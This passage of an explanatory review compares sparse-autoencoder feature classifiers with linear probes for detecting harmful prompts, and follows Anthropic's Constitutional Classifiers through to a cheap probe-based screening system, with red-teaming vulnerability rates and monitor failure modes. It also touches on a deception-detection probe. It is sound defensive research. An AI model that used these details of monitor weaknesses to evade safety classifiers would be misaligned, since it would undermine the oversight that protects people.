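These classifiers used only the last token of each text, whereas Anthropic's features did best on synthetic prompts with max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value across the text. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that max-pooling made Anthropic's comparison unfair to probes on the residual stream. Max-pooling works well for features, but single dimensions of the residual stream mean little on their own, so pooling each one separately can destroy the pattern a probe needs.

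Suppose activations have two dimensions and harm lies along the direction (0.6, −0.8). One token has the activations (3, −4), which score 5 along that direction. A token about something else has (1, 4), which scores −2.6. A feature with this direction would have the values 5 and 0, and max-pooling would keep the 5. Max-pooling the raw dimensions instead gives (3, 4), which mixes the two tokens and scores −1.4, so the evidence of harm is lost.

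Tillman and Mossing saw this effect on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where max-pooling helped classifiers trained on features and hurt those trained on raw activations.

A fairer baseline lets the probe learn which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues used attention pooling:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation vector of token t. The learned vector v measures the property of interest, and the learned vector q sets each token's weight. If v and q both equal (0.6, −0.8) in the example above, the first token gets more than 99.9% of the weight and the prompt scores almost 5.

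With last-token input, feature-based classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the features raised that to 19.6% in a test on 60 of the datasets, but the figure dropped to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention pooling. More than half of the apparent wins had therefore depended on the baselines lacking attention pooling. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) also reported that features performed better on safety-related text, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this study compared features only with single-token probes.

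Anthropic's biology data could still be one of the minority of cases where features perform better. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this because they did not have the dataset, and Bricken and colleagues did not try attention pooling on it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against explaining the conflicting results by pooling alone, because the studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select features. It calls for a study that keeps the model, layer, data, labels and tuning effort fixed and varies the rest.

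### Translated and reworded prompts

In Anthropic's test, the features had their clearest lead on translated and encoded prompts. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on raw activations generally did better on eight datasets whose test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example because the researchers had translated them.

One of these datasets labels sentences by whether they contain the phrase "living room". A single feature classified the sentences with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

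One feature's failure does not show that a classifier with many features would fail, and some features do respond across languages, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did in Claude 3 Sonnet. But Tillman and Mossing trained classifiers with about 1,000 features each on English examples of harassment and violence, and the max-pooled features generalized poorly to other languages compared with last-token probes. Anthropic's multilingual result now looks like an exception, and the formatting flaw in its data may partly explain it.

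Smaller changes than translation also affect features. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts while keeping the underlying request the same. In all 27 SAEs they examined, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper shifted the features more than changing punctuation or single words. They also trained feature-based safety classifiers on two open models, and the classifiers repeatedly mislabeled altered versions of some prompts they had originally labeled correctly. Mei and Ma did not run raw-activation probes on the same prompts, so their result does not show that feature-based classifiers handle these changes worse than such probes do.

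### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task closer to weapons screening. They trained classifiers to recognize prompts whose writers want help with something harmful, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts from different datasets, including jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards) unseen in training and harmless prompts that look harmful.

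They expected a classifier with only a few features to generalize best, because it would have to rely on the most relevant concepts. Instead, an ordinary linear probe reached a ROC AUC of about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. Classifiers with a single feature could not fit the training data. Classifiers with around 20 features fit the data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts.

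The team suspected that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training data contained no real chat responses. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that dialogue formatting matters.

Another experiment helps explain the rest of the gap. The researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUC by about 0.002 or less on familiar data, but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution prompts, or 0.039 after chat training. The SAE was evidently discarding information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

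The loss can be much larger. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a published probe for detecting deception in Qwen3-8B, another open model. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the margin by which the probe separated honest from deceptive examples, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error.

Linear probes scored 0.999 in DeepMind's test, so features could at best have matched them. But that score does not mean linear probes have solved the problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also did not carry over to another.

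DeepMind's team lowered the priority of SAE research, citing its own negative results and several others. In one of these, as Kantamneni and colleagues summarize it, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove bioweapon knowledge from a model by fixing related features at chosen values, but this worked less well than existing methods.

### Finding flaws in the data

Smith and colleagues did find features helpful for checking their datasets. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks. The team found that some harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They fixed this and other formatting differences before running their main comparison. Without that cleanup, the linear probe would probably have learned the same false cues, so the features contributed to its excellent score.

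Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes, then repeated them without SAEs. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, they found that a feature for periods and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end in a period and the human ones in a space. They then ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it was also most active on punctuation.

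The researchers acknowledge a limit of the simpler method. A probe has only one direction, so inspecting it reveals the most important pattern, while a feature-based classifier divides its evidence among many features that a person can examine separately. The formatting flaw in Anthropic's data affected only a minority of examples, so it might be easy to miss with a single probe.

### Replies in defense of features

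Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to DeepMind's conclusion. Marks argued that a classifier restricted to a few SAE features might generalize no better than a probe, even if the SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, not whether the features are good.

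For Marks, a fair test would let people use what they know about the features, keeping those that are relevant and excluding those that are not. This would matter most when a developer cannot collect data that separates the real signal from a false one. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier that had learned to rely on gender, by removing the features related to gender. (Marks concedes that simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.)

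Two experiments, neither a thorough test, found no large benefit from such exclusion. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features by relevance on datasets where features had generalized badly. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, far less than it had dropped when the data changed. When Bricken and colleagues switched off the formatting feature, it made no clear difference on the "human" prompts.

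Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both the DeepMind study and the one on 113 datasets, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes succeed at it and SAEs fail. He would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse, but a large gap suggests that the SAE did not find the right concepts, or that harmful intent is not a single concept in the model.

Artificial data can help here because the researchers who generate it know the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. The best SAE design reached about 0.88, while probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Current SAEs therefore fall short of the true features, whether or not Marks's argument about perfect SAEs is correct.

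The strongest result in favor of features comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages sent to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the team could train only on synthetic messages, but the detector had to work on real ones. Feature-based classifiers generalized to real messages better than any other probe the team tried, including attention probes, and Rakuten put them into use.

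A weapons detector trained on synthetic prompts must also generalize to real ones, but the Rakuten result may not apply to it. The Rakuten detector labels individual tokens, and a phone number is easier to recognize than a dangerous purpose. Goodfire also suggests that its smaller dictionary of 32,768 features may have generalized better because it split concepts less. Much of the data was in Japanese, and on English alone the features had no advantage over raw activations. A small language model trained specifically for the task matched the features on one measure of recall and beat them on another.

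### Anthropic's low-cost monitors

Anthropic's main line of work on weapons requests instead used separate language models to screen prompts and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained these models on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The screening worked well but was expensive. For example, using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

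To reduce the cost, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), reused computations that the protected model performs anyway. They trained detectors for requests about biological weapons on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, with about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. One of their linear probes scores every token and keeps a running average:

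mₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the probe's score for token t, m starts at zero, and the prompt's score is the highest value m reaches. Token scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 give a prompt score of about 0.48, while 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give about 0.79, so a single high-scoring token raises the prompt's score less than a run of them does. The probe combines the dimensions before taking a maximum, which avoids the problem with max-pooling raw activations.

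Another probe appends a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information, then uses the activations at the end of that question. Tillman and Mossing had found that a similar method needed the least training data of those they compared. The two probes did about equally well on Anthropic's test.

The researchers measured performance only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, since a detector that flags more than that would be of little practical use. Both probes were about as good as a separate classifier with 2% of the main model's size, and the running-average probe added almost no cost. Retraining just the model's last layer as a classifier did better still, slightly exceeding a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the cost. (Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential, so its cost figures are only illustrative.)

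The harmful test prompts included 2,500 that had drawn harmful answers from a model in earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards. Those red-teamers were attacking different models and did not know about the new detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that a probe might do worse against attackers who target it directly, and say developers should test this before relying on one.

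### Constitutional Classifiers++

The next system faced such attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the separate screens for prompts and answers with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates each answer together with its prompt. They then added a first stage that uses less compute, and finally made that stage a linear probe.

Training this probe raises a difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score the text as the model writes it. A harmful exchange may begin with many harmless tokens, and the probe should not learn to flag those. The researchers therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position's contribution to the training loss:

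wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at token t, before conversion to a probability. The loss gives most of its weight to tokens that the probe scores as harmful and almost none to those it scores as harmless. Scoring the innocent opening of a harmful exchange as harmless therefore adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

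The probe uses activations from every layer of the model, and using fewer layers made it worse. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, it missed roughly 1.4% of successful attacks when the researchers set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. That was almost as good as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone.

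In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the Haiku-based classifier. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

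| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system needs only about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

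The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38% refusal rate. Compared with the newer version of that design in the table, the drop is just under a third. The two-stage system without a probe refused fewer requests than the final system. The refusal rate also limits precision. If 100 of every million prompts were harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, and a system refused 500 per million, at most a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

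The evidence on robustness is encouraging but based on very few vulnerabilities. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the two-stage system without a probe. The true rate for the final system could easily be several times higher, since the estimate relies on a single case. No red-teamer found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

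Anthropic's two probe-based designs use raw activations rather than SAE features, as do the probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini. Both Anthropic publications mention feature-based classifiers only when describing related work. In that discussion, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say that linear probing has proved hard to beat, though features can help debug training data. Neither publication reports comparing the two approaches for these systems, so this doesn't show that Anthropic tried features and rejected them. One reason to leave features out may be that a feature-based version of a probe that uses every layer could require a separate SAE for each layer.
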